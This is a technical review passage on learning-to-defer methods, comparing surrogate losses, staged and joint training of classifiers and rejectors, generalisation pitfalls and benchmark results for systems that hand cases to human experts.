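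Liu and colleagues considered choosing the highest-scoring expert, whether correct or not. The loss would then jump whenever an incorrect expert overtook a correct one, and gradient descent can't handle such jumps. If the choice is limited to correct experts, the loss stays continuous when the top expert changes, because the two experts' scores are equal at that moment.

PiCCE is consistent if adding the best expert for an input to a group always raises the chance that someone in the group is right by more than adding any other expert would. This condition can fail when the best expert mostly duplicates the others, although PiCCE may still work. With real experts, its results were good but not perfect. On Chaoyang, one of two datasets with answers from real people, going from two experts to eight raised the error from 1.3% to 3.4% with extra labels and from 1.2% to 2.0% with PiCCE.

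Choosing a single expert to reward pushes down the scores of the others, including those who were also right, because all the options share one total. An expert who starts with a slightly higher score is therefore likely to keep being chosen, much as a classifier under hard allocation may keep the cases on which it started out ahead. In a synthetic test in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates*, PiCCE never chose a rare specialist on cases where another expert was also right.

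That paper proposes a decoupled surrogate instead. The labels have their own set of probabilities p, which add up to 1, and each of the J experts has a separate estimate u_j of the chance of being right:

L = −log p_y − (λ / J) · Σ [ t_j · log u_j + (1 − t_j) · log(1 − u_j) ]

t_j is 1 if expert j was right and 0 if not, and λ sets how much the experts count in total. The system compares the highest p with the highest u. When the loss changes the label scores, the experts' answers play no part, so those scores learn from every case exactly as they would if there were no experts.

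On CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated experts who largely duplicated each other, the decoupled system was right 91.9% of the time. PiCCE was right 85.9% of the time, less than the 90.8% an ordinary classifier reached alone. The decoupled loss also has a bound on the system's excess error that doesn't grow with the number of experts, as long as λ grows in proportion to that number.

The results on Covertype, a dataset of forest types, are less convincing. The experts there were five other trained models. The decoupled system's classifier was right 94.1% of the time, but the system as a whole was right only 93.4% of the time. If both figures cover the same test cases, deferring made the system slightly less accurate than its classifier alone.

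### Training in two stages

Apart from the shared network, the decoupled surrogate is very close to one of the earliest methods. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argued that automating a task requires deciding which cases to give to the algorithm, as well as asking whether it beats people on average. That decision requires estimating both the algorithm's error and the human's error on each case. They found that even basic rules for making this decision improved results on heavily studied medical tasks.

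Mozannar and Sontag describe the resulting method in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on all the cases, with no regard to the human.
2. Train a second model to predict whether the human's answer will match the true label.
3. On a new case, defer if the second model gives the human a higher chance of being right than the classifier gives its own answer.

With unlimited data and flexible models, this reproduces the ideal rule. In practice, it relies on two separately trained models whose probabilities must be comparable. If the classifier's confidence is 99% when it is right only 90% of the time, the system will keep cases that should have gone to a human who is 95% accurate.

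The confidence comparison can also need more data. Mozannar and Sontag trained on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a human who was perfect on half of the classes and guessed on the others. The confidence comparison was right 62.3% of the time, and a system trained with their own loss was right 70.1% of the time. They attribute the difference to the confidence comparison having to train two networks instead of one. But their system also benefited from using the human far more, since it kept only 36% of the images, while the confidence comparison kept 73%. When trained on all 50,000 images, the two kept about the same share and their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

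Staged training has an advantage when human answers are scarce, because the classifier doesn't need them. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images that had labels but no human answers, and about 5,000 from CIFAR-10H that had both. The confidence comparison could use all of these images directly. To use their loss, they first had to train a model to predict which images the annotators would get wrong, then fill in the missing answers. Their system was right on 96.3% of the test images, compared with 95.1% for the confidence comparison, but it deferred 48% of them, while the confidence comparison deferred 21%.

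On the hate speech data, both methods produced systems that were right on about 93% of tweets when paired with a simulated moderator who was right about 90% of the time in any dialect. The systems differed more in fairness. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African American English more often than other harmless tweets, by 23 percentage points. The moderator's gap was only 3 points, yet adding the moderator made the system less fair than the classifier alone, with a gap of 45 points under the confidence comparison and 29 under Mozannar and Sontag's loss.

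### Learning only the rejector

Once the classifier is fixed, the second stage can learn directly when to defer, an approach called post-hoc deferral. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that this task becomes simple with one human and 0-1 error. If the classifier and the human are both right or both wrong, it makes no difference who predicts. The rejector can ignore those cases and train only on the ones where exactly one of them is right, learning to predict which.

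This can leave the classifier few cases to learn from. If the classifier is right 90% of the time and the human 85%, and their mistakes are independent, only 22% of the cases contribute to training.

The shortcut also fails when deferrals are limited, because it doesn't account for how much each deferral improves accuracy. Suppose exactly one party is right on 2% of short tweets, and it is always the human. On sarcastic tweets, exactly one is right half the time, and it is the human in 80% of those cases. Deferring a sarcastic tweet raises expected accuracy by 30 percentage points, and deferring a short one raises it by 2. But a rejector that predicts only which party is right when the other is wrong would defer the short tweets first, because in those cases it is always the human.

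*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* takes a different approach, in which every case counts. It gives each case a weight for the classifier and another for the human:

w = exp(−loss / γ)

A party's weight falls as its loss rises, at a rate set by the temperature γ. This reweighting gives two versions of the dataset, one concentrated on cases that suit the classifier and one on cases that suit the human. A scorer then learns to predict from x which version a case is more likely to come from, and the system defers if the score for the classifier is below a threshold.

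For the tweet in the first section, the classifier's loss was 0.511 and the human's was 0.223. With γ = 0.5, the weights are 0.36 and 0.64, so on this evidence the scorer should give the classifier 36%. The operator can defer more or fewer cases by moving the threshold, without retraining, but changing γ requires retraining.

With 0-1 error, a right answer has a weight of 1 and, at γ = 0.5, a wrong answer has a weight of 0.135. Whichever of the classifier and the human is right more often therefore has the higher average weight, and the method is consistent if there is no deferral cost. With a deferral cost, the classifier and the human need different temperatures.

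Other losses don't have this guarantee when labels are noisy, because the option with the higher average weight may not have the lower average loss. Suppose that on one kind of input the classifier's loss is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, while the human's is always 0.5. The human's average loss is half the classifier's. But the classifier's average weight is 0.51 and the human's is 0.37, so a scorer with a threshold of one half would choose the classifier.

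The experiments used larger neural networks in place of humans. On clean data, the density-ratio method performed about as well as the competing methods. When the researchers added label noise, made some classes rare or trained the larger network mainly on certain classes, the density-ratio method generally ranked first or second. Deferring based on the classifier's own confidence failed badly in one test with a specialised expert. A rejector that predicted the difference in correctness did better than the density-ratio method on two datasets but failed on another.

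### Language models with fixed answers

Post-hoc deferral suits large language models, which are usually too expensive to retrain for every group of experts. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and learn when to defer while the system is in use. In their main example, the model answers each question several times and the system takes the most common answer. The number of answers that agree serves as a confidence level. At first, nobody knows how often the model is right at each level.

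The system defers when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of asking an expert. If an error costs 10 and a review costs 2, it defers when the model's chance of being right is below 80%. The cost of asking also includes the delay each question adds to the experts' queue. If a long queue adds 3, the system defers only below 50%. Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, so their rule is closer to Chow's reject option with a changing penalty than to a comparison with a fallible human.

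The system learns whether the model was right only after an expert reviews the question. If the first few reviewed answers at some level all happen to be wrong, the system keeps deferring and soon corrects its estimate of the model's accuracy. But if they all happen to be right, it may stop deferring at that level and never correct an estimate that is too high. The algorithm therefore uses the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. This estimate starts at zero, so the system tends to defer a lot at first and less as evidence accumulates.

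Saketos and colleagues compared its total cost with that of a system that knows the accuracies from the start. They proved that the difference grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions if no accuracy is too close to a threshold where the decision changes. In tests with Qwen language models on mathematics problems and medical exam questions, accounting for the queue mattered most when the experts were slow.

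In this setting, only the deferred cases receive a label. Differentiable triage can skip them because its training dataset is already fully labelled. A system that learned during deployment only from the cases it kept would have no labels.

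## Whether an allocation made with known labels works on new cases

Differentiable triage uses the known labels of its training cases both to train the classifier and to decide which cases the classifier keeps. The second use causes trouble. Theorem 3 compares the expected losses for a given input x, so two tweets with the same x always go to the same party. The expected losses are unknown during training, so Okati and colleagues instead estimate the best allocation from the observed labels and human answers. Two tweets with the same x can then go to different parties just because their labels differ. The rejector's only input is x, so it can't reproduce that split on new tweets.

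### Ten identical tweets

Suppose ten training tweets have the same x. Seven have label 1 and three have label 0, and the classifier correctly gives label 1 a probability of 0.7. Moderators can read the rest of each conversation and are right 60% of the time, whichever label is true. Assume that enough moderators have voted to make the 60% estimate accurate, and that deferrals are unlimited.

| Tweets | Classifier loss | Human loss | Who predicts |
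|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with label 1 | 0.36 | 0.51 | Classifier |
| Three with label 0 | 1.20 | 0.51 | Human |

The classifier is right on all seven tweets it keeps. On average, the moderators get 40% of the other three wrong, which is 1.2 of the ten tweets, so the training error is 12%.

On new tweets with this x, no rejector can get an error below 30%. Keeping them all gives 30%, deferring them all gives 40%, and deferring some at random gives something in between. More data wouldn't help, because even with ten million such tweets the training error would still be 12%, the chance that the classifier and the moderator are both wrong (0.3 × 0.4).

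The training procedure averages the smaller of the classifier's and the human's losses on each case, whereas Theorem 3 takes the smaller of their average losses for each x. The first number is never higher than the second, and it is lower whenever the classifier has the smaller loss on some cases with the same x and the human has the smaller loss on others. The training loss is then too low an estimate of the loss on new cases, even without ordinary overfitting.

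The split also makes the classifier overconfident, because it now trains only on the seven tweets with label 1 and learns to predict that label with certainty. This raises its loss on the three deferred tweets, which makes them even more certain to stay deferred. The system's average NLL on the training tweets falls from 0.40 towards 0.15. But if the classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.99, its expected NLL on new tweets is 1.39, up from 0.61 before the specialised training. It still predicts label 1 every time and is still right 70% of the time, but the overconfidence matters if anyone uses its probabilities later, for example to decide whether a better moderator should take over.

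The rejector does about as well as it can here. Three of the ten tweets are marked "defer", so a network fitted to the marks outputs about 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.5, it keeps every tweet, and the error is 30%. The nearest-neighbour rule from the earlier work on ridge regression would do slightly worse. If it copied the mark of one of the ten tweets at random, it would keep 70% of new tweets and be wrong 33% of the time.

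A related technique called multiple choice learning has the same trouble with confidence. It trains several networks together and, on each case, updates only the one that did best on the true label. *Confident Multiple Choice Learning* (2017) reports that, of five networks trained this way on images, one recognised 93.6% of the airplanes and the other four recognised none, whereas five networks trained independently each recognised about 86%. The specialists look very accurate if someone who knows the answer picks which one to use, but the error rate was often very high when the system had to give a single answer by averaging their outputs.

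*Resilient Multiple Choice Learning* (2023) describes two remedies from that literature. One is to update the losing networks too, with a small weight. In the tweet example, giving the three deferred tweets a tenth of the normal weight would lower the classifier's probability from 1 to 0.96, and giving them half would lower it to 0.82. The other is to train a separate network to score each specialist, which is close to what a rejector does.

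### One human answer per case

The ten-tweet example included an accurate estimate of the moderators' skill. If each case instead has only one human answer, and probabilities are clipped at 0.01 and 0.99, the human loss is 0.01 when the answer is right and 4.61 when it is wrong. The classifier's loss almost always falls between these two values, so without a binding budget it trains almost entirely on the cases the human got wrong.

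If the same ten tweets each have one answer from a moderator who is right 60% of the time, the system on average defers the six that the moderator got right and keeps the four that the moderator got wrong. The moderator is equally good on both labels, so the kept tweets still have labels 1 and 0 in a ratio of seven to three, and the classifier stays at 0.7. This time the rejector goes wrong. Six of the ten tweets are marked "defer", so it defers every new tweet with this x. The error is 40%, when keeping them would have given 30%.

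A better classifier wouldn't change this. If it were right 95% of the time and gave its answer a probability of 0.95, its loss on a correct answer would be 0.05, still higher than 0.01. The marks would be the same and the system would still defer everything, with an error of 40% instead of the classifier's 5%. The rejector has learned how often the human is right, almost regardless of the classifier. Moving the cutoff would change how many cases it defers, but it would still rank them only by the human's accuracy.

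Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, make the same point in general form. They first prove that, if no two inputs are identical, ranking cases by the difference in loss gives the best allocation of the training sample. Then they show that the resulting marks don't contain enough information to find the best rule for new cases. One of their examples fits the single-answer problem exactly. It has two situations, and x is no help in either:

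| | Two thirds of cases | One third of cases | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | Only the human is right | Only the classifier is right | Defer everything |
| Second situation | Both are right | Only the classifier is right | Keep everything |

If the human takes every case that they got right, two thirds of the cases are marked "defer" in both situations, even though the classifier never makes a mistake in the second. Charusaie and Samadi say that swapping the two rules gives an error of 2/3 in both situations. The error in the second is 1/3, but their argument only needs the best rules to differ. Reducing the four possible outcomes (both right, both wrong, only the human right, or only the classifier right) to a yes-or-no mark removes the difference between the two situations.

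The problem is worst if all the human's mistakes are on cases with the same true label. Suppose a moderator answers 1 every time. The moderator is wrong exactly when the true label is 0, so the classifier trains only on tweets labeled 0 and learns to predict 0 for every tweet. The system then answers 1 for every tweet it defers and 0 for every tweet it keeps. To make the system accurate, the rejector must predict each tweet's label from x, which was the original task.

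A human with one fixed answer also appears in the hardness proof of Mozannar and colleagues, where the classifier and the rejector have to solve the task together. They can do this well by dividing the work, but not if the classifier trains only on the human's mistakes. Suppose each tweet has a severity score spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the true label is 0 for scores between 3 and 7 and 1 for all others. The classifier and the rejector can each use only one cutoff on the score, and the human always answers 1. The pair makes no errors if the classifier predicts 1 below a score of 3 and 0 above it, and the rejector defers everything above 7. But a classifier trained only on the human's mistakes sees only label 0, so it predicts 0 everywhere. The rejector would then have to separate the middle of the range from both ends, which it can't do with a single cutoff, so the lowest error it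 can reach is 30%.

A binding budget makes these problems less severe, because the classifier must then keep some cases that the human got right. Replacing NLL with 0-1 error, as Mozannar and colleagues did for single answers, removes the arbitrary clipping. But taken literally and without a budget, the rule then trains the classifier only on cases where it is already right and the human is wrong, so it never learns from its own mistakes. Mozannar and colleagues say that differentiable triage underperformed in their tests because it had only single answers.

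### When observed losses are good enough

The observed loss can differ from the expected loss because both the label and the human's answers vary among cases with the same x. If x almost determines the label and many people have labelled each case, this variation matters little, and the sorting rule is close to the one in Theorem 3. Having many annotators isn't enough by itself. In the first example, the estimate of the human's skill was accurate, and variation in the labels alone caused the split.

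Okati and colleagues' experiments were fairly well protected from label noise. Their synthetic task had no noise in the true values. On the real data, the labels came from a majority vote, which is more predictable than a single vote. If each voter independently calls a certain kind of case "offensive" 60% of the time, the majority of five voters will do so 68% of the time, and the majority of 31 about 87% of the time. Label noise should therefore be less of a problem for Galaxy Zoo than for the tweets, which had far fewer annotators each.

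Other labels record what happened later, such as whether a patient got worse or a defendant reoffended. Adding annotators can't make these outcomes predictable, and the human often knows things that x leaves out. These are also the tasks where deferral can help most.

If the labels are noisy, averaging the losses over similar inputs before comparing them solves the problem. On the ten tweets, the classifier's average 0-1 error is 30% and the human's is 40%, so the classifier keeps all ten and continues to train on them. Averaging NLLs would still favour the human, with 0.51 against the classifier's 0.61, because of the bias in the human's NLL described earlier, but all ten tweets would go to the same party.

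Few real inputs are identical, so averaging requires some measure of similarity, and it can mislead if people behave differently on inputs that look alike to the model. The method in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) generates the missing expert answers from as few as 50 labels per simulated expert and closes most of the performance gap. But it assumes that experts are consistently right or consistently wrong on each type of input, which isn't true of a moderator who is right 60% of the time on one wording. A little noise in the first labels can also do disproportionate harm.

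### The rejector's own mistakes

Even if the marks were perfect, the rejector would still have to learn to predict them from x. Okati and colleagues train it with the usual negative log-likelihood. At test time, the human takes the cases where the rejector's output is above a cutoff chosen by cross-validation.

The paper reports two checks of the rejector. The first is its loss on the training marks, which fell steadily during training. This shows that the network could fit the marks, but not that it would work on new cases. The second check, in Appendix D, uses test cases. It divides the classifier's loss on each case by the human's and compares the ratios for kept and deferred cases at budgets of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The ratios were higher for the deferred cases, as they should be.

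This is reasonable evidence that the rejector learned something useful, but it doesn't measure how much its mistakes add to the loss. The plots show medians and quartiles, and two groups can have well-separated medians and still contain many misplaced cases. The budget is also meant to ration the gain from deferring, which is the difference between the two losses and not their ratio. If the classifier's loss is 0.02 and the human's is 0.01, the ratio is 2 and deferring gains 0.01. If the losses are 1.5 and 1, the ratio is only 1.5, but deferring gains 0.5.

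The whole system's test error rates include the rejector's mistakes, and differentiable triage still did well by that measure, so the gap didn't prevent the method from working on those two datasets. Okati and colleagues left the method's generalisation error as an open question.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that rejectors can work on new cases. It measures the causal effect of deferral on the deferred test cases, which is the human's accuracy on them minus the accuracy the classifier would have had. It tests seven systems, including differentiable triage, and reports the most accurate one on each dataset in detail. On the hate speech data, the human was 1.9 percentage points more accurate than the classifier over all the test tweets. With a target of keeping 90% of the tweets, the system deferred roughly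 10%, which its rejector chose from x alone. The human was 29.5 points more accurate than the classifier on those deferred tweets.

The results on a version of Galaxy Zoo were much weaker. Deferring lowered accuracy when the classifier's target coverage was below 70%. At 80% and 90%, the estimated effects were gains of 6.8 and 9.6 points, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero after a correction for the number of tests.

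The rejector's mistakes reduce accuracy more when the classifier has specialised, because a specialised classifier does poorly on the cases left to the human in training. Suppose a system handles plain abuse and community slang in equal numbers, and its rejector sends some share of each to the wrong party. As in the first table of invented numbers, moderators are right on 80% of the abuse and 95% of the slang, and an ordinary classifier on 95% and 60%. Specialised training raises the classifier's accuracy to 97% on abuse but lets it fall to 30% on slang.

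| Rejector's mistakes | System with ordinary classifier | System with specialised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| 10% of each kind | 92.5% | 91.9% |

The two systems are equally accurate when the rejector gets about 6% of the cases wrong. Beyond that, specialising does more harm than good.

Okati and colleagues suggest treating the task as level set estimation, so the rejector would learn from the observed differences in loss instead of the marks. This keeps the size of each difference, which the marks leave out. It also prioritizes cases with large gains, because misplacing one of them increases the loss much more than misplacing a case whose gain is close to the threshold. The approach would fix the rejector but not the classifier, which would already have been trained on the cases selected by their labels.

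### Allocating cases without looking at their labels

To fix the classifier as well, the allocation has to use predicted losses instead of observed ones. The two models used in the confidence comparison can provide these, since one estimates the label probabilities and the other estimates the human's chance of being right. The second model needs only one human answer per case because it learns from many similar cases. If it is trained with NLL on whether each answer was right, its best output for the ten tweets is 0.6, even though each answer was either right or wrong.

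*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) takes this route, training the classifier and the rejector separately on limited human data with losses of this kind, and shows that the two converge to the best possible pair. Charusaie and Samadi also estimate the probabilities on the training data, then set the cutoffs on separate validation data. They prove that if a constraint such as a budget holds on n validation cases, then with high probability it holds on new cases up to an error that shrinks roughly like √(log n / n). Their experiments tested fairness constraints, so they don't show how much accuracy differentiable triage loses by using observed labels.

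*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* involves the same choice between averaging first and comparing first. One version of its method averages each party's loss over the possible labels, then turns that average into a weight. This reproduces the ideal threshold rule exactly but requires the true label probabilities. The version the researchers recommend in practice computes a weight from each observed label and averages afterwards. It is easier to compute but follows a somewhat different rule, which gives extra importance to labels on which the expert does well.

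The models that predict the losses shouldn't be trained on the cases they score. A flexible network can memorise its training tweets, so its loss on them is a poor guide to its loss on similar new ones. Under hard allocation, memorising also makes the split look good, because the classifier's loss drops on whichever tweets it keeps. The simplest protection is to hold out some cases, compute the classifier's and the human's losses on them, and train the rejector only on those cases.

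Cross-fitting does this without giving up any data. It divides the cases into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them and scores the fifth, then repeats this until every case has been scored by a model that didn't train on it. This takes five training runs instead of one. Cross-fitting also doesn't solve the problem of the ten tweets unless the system averages or predicts the losses. A held-out tweet still has an observed label, and sorting by that label would split identical tweets as before.

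To allocate cases by predicted loss, differentiable triage needs a model that estimates the label probabilities. If those estimates are good enough to allocate the cases, the model could itself be the classifier. Training a separate classifier therefore makes sense mainly when the classifier has to be small or easy to interpret and a larger model is available during training.

Training the rejector jointly with the classifier is another way to prevent the allocation from depending on the label. The rejector's score is a function of x from the start, so ten identical tweets always get the same score. Verma and Nalisnick train such a score with one human answer per case. At the minimum of their loss, the rejector's score for these tweets would be 0.6 and the score for label 1 would be 0.7, so the system would keep all ten.

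Some joint methods don't protect the classifier, though. With the deferral probability s fixed at 0.5, the expected loss of Madras and colleagues weights all ten tweets equally, so the classifier stays at 0.7. The mixture likelihood gives more weight to the tweets where the classifier gave the true label a higher probability, and the classifier settles at 0.94. This is a milder form of the selection that drives it to 1 under hard allocation.

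Mozannar and colleagues mix their loss with the classifier's ordinary NLL on every case, including the deferred ones. They do this mainly to get more training signal for complex models, but it also penalizes unrealistic probabilities. The mixed loss is no longer realizable-consistent, so they set the rejector's cutoff to the value that gives the highest system accuracy on validation data.

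## When specialising the classifier pays

Specialised training can improve a system only through the cases the classifier keeps. If the allocation stays the same, the gain in system accuracy is the share of cases the classifier keeps multiplied by its improvement in accuracy on them. A classifier that keeps 40% of the tweets and becomes 20 percentage points more accurate on them adds 8 percentage points to the system's accuracy.

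Specialising the classifier gains little if an ordinary classifier already does well on the cases it keeps. When Mozannar and Sontag tested the confidence comparison on CIFAR-10H, the classifier kept 79% of the images and was right on 96.1% of them. Classifying all of those images correctly would have raised overall accuracy by only about 3 points.

### A limited classifier with two groups to fit

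The two-group example from the first section shows how the gain can be large. The human is perfect on the larger group, which has two clusters. In one cluster, only a complicated curved boundary separates the labels. In the other, nothing in x separates them, and the human relies on side information. In the smaller group, a linear classifier does as well as any other. A linear rejector can separate the two groups.

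Here are some invented accuracies for this setting, with 60% of the cases in the larger group and the human taking all of them:

| Classifier | Larger group | Smaller group | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight boundary, trained on everything | 70% | 75% | 90% |
| Straight boundary, trained on the smaller group | 50% | 95% | 98% |
| Flexible classifier, trained on everything | 80% | 95% | 98% |

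The straight boundary has to compromise between the groups, so giving up on the larger one adds 8 points. The flexible classifier can learn the curved boundary without getting worse on the smaller group, so specialising adds nothing. Deferring still helps the flexible classifier a lot, because no classifier can learn the cluster where the human uses side information.

Mozannar and Sontag's 200 synthetic trials followed a similar pattern, with ten inputs, 1,000 training cases and groups of random size. With α = 0, their loss beat the confidence comparison by 6.4 points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1). It beat the loss of Madras and colleagues, which also lets the classifier neglect deferred cases, by only 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.1).

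### How much staged training can lose

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, tried to bound how much a system loses by ignoring the human when training the classifier. They compared two procedures on two-label tasks. Staged training picks the classifier with the lowest error on all cases, then the best rejector for that classifier. Joint training picks the pair with the lowest system error. They compared the procedures assuming unlimited data and exact minimisation, so the gap between them comes entirely from limits on which classifiers and rejectors they can choose.

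They measured those limits by VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. A straight line in a plane can do this for three points at the corners of a triangle, but for no set of four, so its VC dimension is 3. A linear classifier with k inputs has a VC dimension of k + 1. If d_H is the VC dimension of the classifier's class and d_R that of the rejector's, Theorem 1 states that

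1 / (d_H + 1) ≤ gap ≤ d_R / d_H

The gap here is the difference in error rate on the worst possible combination of task and human. Some values:

| d_H | d_R | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 25% | 100% |
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% | 3% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.0% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |

Four points at the corners of a square illustrate the lower bound. Opposite corners have the same label, so any straight line gets at least one corner wrong. One corner holds 28% of the cases and the others hold 24% each, and the human is right only on the 28% corner. Staged training finds a line that gets one of the 24% corners wrong. The human is wrong there too, so the rejector can't fix the mistake and the error is 24%. Joint training gives the 28% corner to the human and draws a line that is right on the other three, for an error of zero. As the corners become equally common, the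 gap approaches 25%, which is 1 / (3 + 1).

The bounds shrink as d_H grows because a richer classifier could label all four corners correctly, so giving one up would not help. The upper bound grows with d_R because a richer rejector can divide the cases in more ways, some of which may suit a specialised classifier very well. Joint training has no advantage if the rejector can only keep everything or defer everything.

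The theorem is less useful in practice than it looks. Okati and colleagues gave their rejector the same architecture as the classifier, which makes d_R and d_H about equal, so the upper bound is about 100%. The gap is also defined for the most favourable classes with the given VC dimensions, so the gap for a particular kind of classifier can exceed the upper bound. For instance, giving the square 17 extra inputs that are always zero raises the VC dimension of a linear classifier from 3 to 20. If the rejector still uses only the original two inputs, the upper bound is 15%, but the gap is still 24% because the extra inputs carry no information.

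The lower bound doesn't hold for every class either, although Charusaie and colleagues say it does. One counterexample is the class of classifiers that store one answer for each of d particular inputs and predict 0 for everything else, which has VC dimension d. The best stored answer for each input is its most common label, whichever other cases the human takes, so staged training already finds the best classifier and the gap is zero. The gap depends on whether fitting some cases makes the classifier worse on others, and VC dimension is only a rough guide to that.

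The general pattern still agrees with most of Wilder and colleagues' results, in which joint training usually helped small networks more than larger ones.

### When human answers are scarce

Theorem 1 assumes unlimited data, but many datasets have labels for every case and human answers for only a few. A hospital may have thousands of labelled X-rays but very few readings by a new radiologist. Staged training can still train the classifier on all the labelled cases, whereas joint training, at least in its basic form, can use only those that also have human answers.

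Charusaie and colleagues compared upper bounds on the error of the two procedures (Proposition 1). Each bound includes the classifier's Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily it can fit random labels. For a class with VC dimension d trained on n cases, this term shrinks roughly like √(d/n). Suppose d is 100 and only 1,000 cases have human answers, while another 100,000 don't. Ignoring constants, the classifier's term is about 0.32 for joint training and 0.03 for staged training.

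The rejector's terms depend on the 1,000 cases under both procedures. One depends on the number of human mistakes, because a rejector has to learn where the human goes wrong. If the human is wrong on 10% of the 1,000 cases, that term is as large as it would be with a sample of only 50. So the extra labelled cases shrink the classifier's term, but the number of human answers still limits the whole system. Charusaie and colleagues note that the number of human answers needed for a given accuracy grows at the same rate under both procedures.

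The proposition also assumes that the model class contains the best possible classifier. Specialising can't help then, so the comparison includes the drawback of joint training without its main benefit. With a limited classifier and few human answers, joint training has both the benefit and the drawback, and neither result shows how many human answers are needed for the benefit to outweigh the drawback.

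Joint methods can also make some use of cases without human answers. On CIFAR-10H, Mozannar and Sontag filled in the missing answers with a model, as described earlier. They also tried a simpler approach, first training the network on the cases without human answers, then fine-tuning it to defer using the cases that had them. This system was right 96.0% of the time, 0.3 points less than with the filled-in answers, and it kept 61% of the images instead of 52%. Charusaie and colleagues designed a method to reduce the number of human answers needed as far as possible by choosing which cases to show the human.

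### Why the best pair is hard to find

A specialised classifier can be hard to find even when it would be much better. When a straight boundary can separate two labels perfectly, linear programming finds one efficiently. Mozannar and colleagues proved that adding a linear rejector makes this task NP-hard, even if some linear classifier and rejector together make no mistakes.

Their proof turns an older problem into a deferral problem. Suppose a tweet counts as hate speech only if it passes two linear tests, perhaps one for abusive language and one for references to a protected group. The moderator answers "not hate speech" every time. A perfect system is then possible:

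- the rejector defers every tweet that fails the second test, and the moderator's fixed answer is right for all of them;
- the classifier applies the first test to the remaining tweets.

This system answers "hate speech" exactly when a tweet passes both tests. Conversely, any linear classifier and rejector amount to a pair of tests with the same error. A method that always found a perfect classifier and rejector could therefore recover two unknown tests from labelled examples, a problem known as learning an intersection of halfspaces. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that this is NP-hard. In 2011, Khot and Saket proved the stronger result mentioned earlier, that even doing slightly better than a coin flip is hard.

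Finding the classifier and the rejector together is hard, but either is easy to find once the other is known. Given a perfect rejector, linear programming can find a straight boundary that separates the labels of the kept tweets. If the classifier is perfect instead, the rejector only has to separate the tweets the classifier gets wrong from those the human gets wrong. A method that alternates between the two, such as differentiable triage, can get stuck, as in the earlier example with mild and severe tweets.

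Mozannar and colleagues also proved a hardness result for data on which no pair is perfect, but the hardness comes from fitting a linear classifier to noisy labels, not from deferral. Their proof uses a human who is always wrong, so the best system never defers. That leaves only the fitting problem, which was already known to be hard.

### An exact method for small problems

NP-hard problems of moderate size can often be solved in practice. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the linear case as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and every formula is linear. Commercial solvers can handle fairly large programs of this kind.

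For each training case i, let r_i be 1 if the system defers and 0 if not, and let t_i be 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if not. The classifier's mistake counts only if the system keeps the case, which would normally require the product (1 − r_i) · t_i. Products of variables aren't linear, so the program uses a third variable, φ_i, instead:

minimise Σ ( φ_i + r_i · 1[human wrong on case i] ), subject to φ_i ≥ t_i − r_i and φ_i ≥ 0

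If the system keeps a case and the classifier gets it wrong, φ_i must be at least 1. Otherwise φ_i can be 0, and minimising the sum makes it 0. Further constraints link each r_i and t_i to the linear rejector and classifier, and these work only if no training case lies exactly on a boundary.

A budget adds one constraint, that the r_i sum to at most b times the number of cases. Okati and colleagues also choose a value of r for each training case, but they can choose it freely. Here each r_i must come from a linear function of x, so two identical tweets always go to the same party, and the program can't split them by label as the sorting rule did in the previous section.

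With 1,000 training cases, the integer program has 2,000 yes-or-no variables, and its running time rises with dataset size. It can also overfit, so it may need a penalty on large weights. In one synthetic test with 1,000 cases, the best possible pair had an error of 7.5%, the integer program 11.2%, RealizableSurrogate 17.8%, and Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the best of the earlier methods, 21.4%. If the solver found the exact minimum, the 3.7-point gap between the integer program and the best possible pair is due to the limited data, and the further 6.6 points for RealizableSurrogate are due to minimising a smooth loss instead of the error itself.

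### Results on twelve tasks

Mozannar and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison that includes differentiable triage. They tested seven methods on twelve tasks, using five random splits of each dataset and the same learning rate and number of training rounds for every method. Five of the methods appear below, with the percentage of test cases each system got right. The confidence threshold trains the classifier on every case, as the confidence comparison does, and defers a case to the human when the classifier's confidence is below a cutoff.

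| Task | Differentiable triage | Confidence threshold | Confidence comparison | Loss of Madras and colleagues | Realizable-Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, perfect pair exists | 87.0 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Synthetic, no perfect pair | 77.0 | 79.7 | 83.6 | 77.4 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-K, simulated human | 74.9 | 74.7 | 62.1 | 55.0 | 79.5 |
| COMPAS | 66.2 | 67.8 | 67.7 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
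| CIFAR-10H | 94.9 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| Hate speech | 90.6 | 92.6 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 92.4 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 89.8 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 85.6 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 75.6 | 80.9 | 79.2 | 76.1 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 65.5 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 60.4 | 75.5 |
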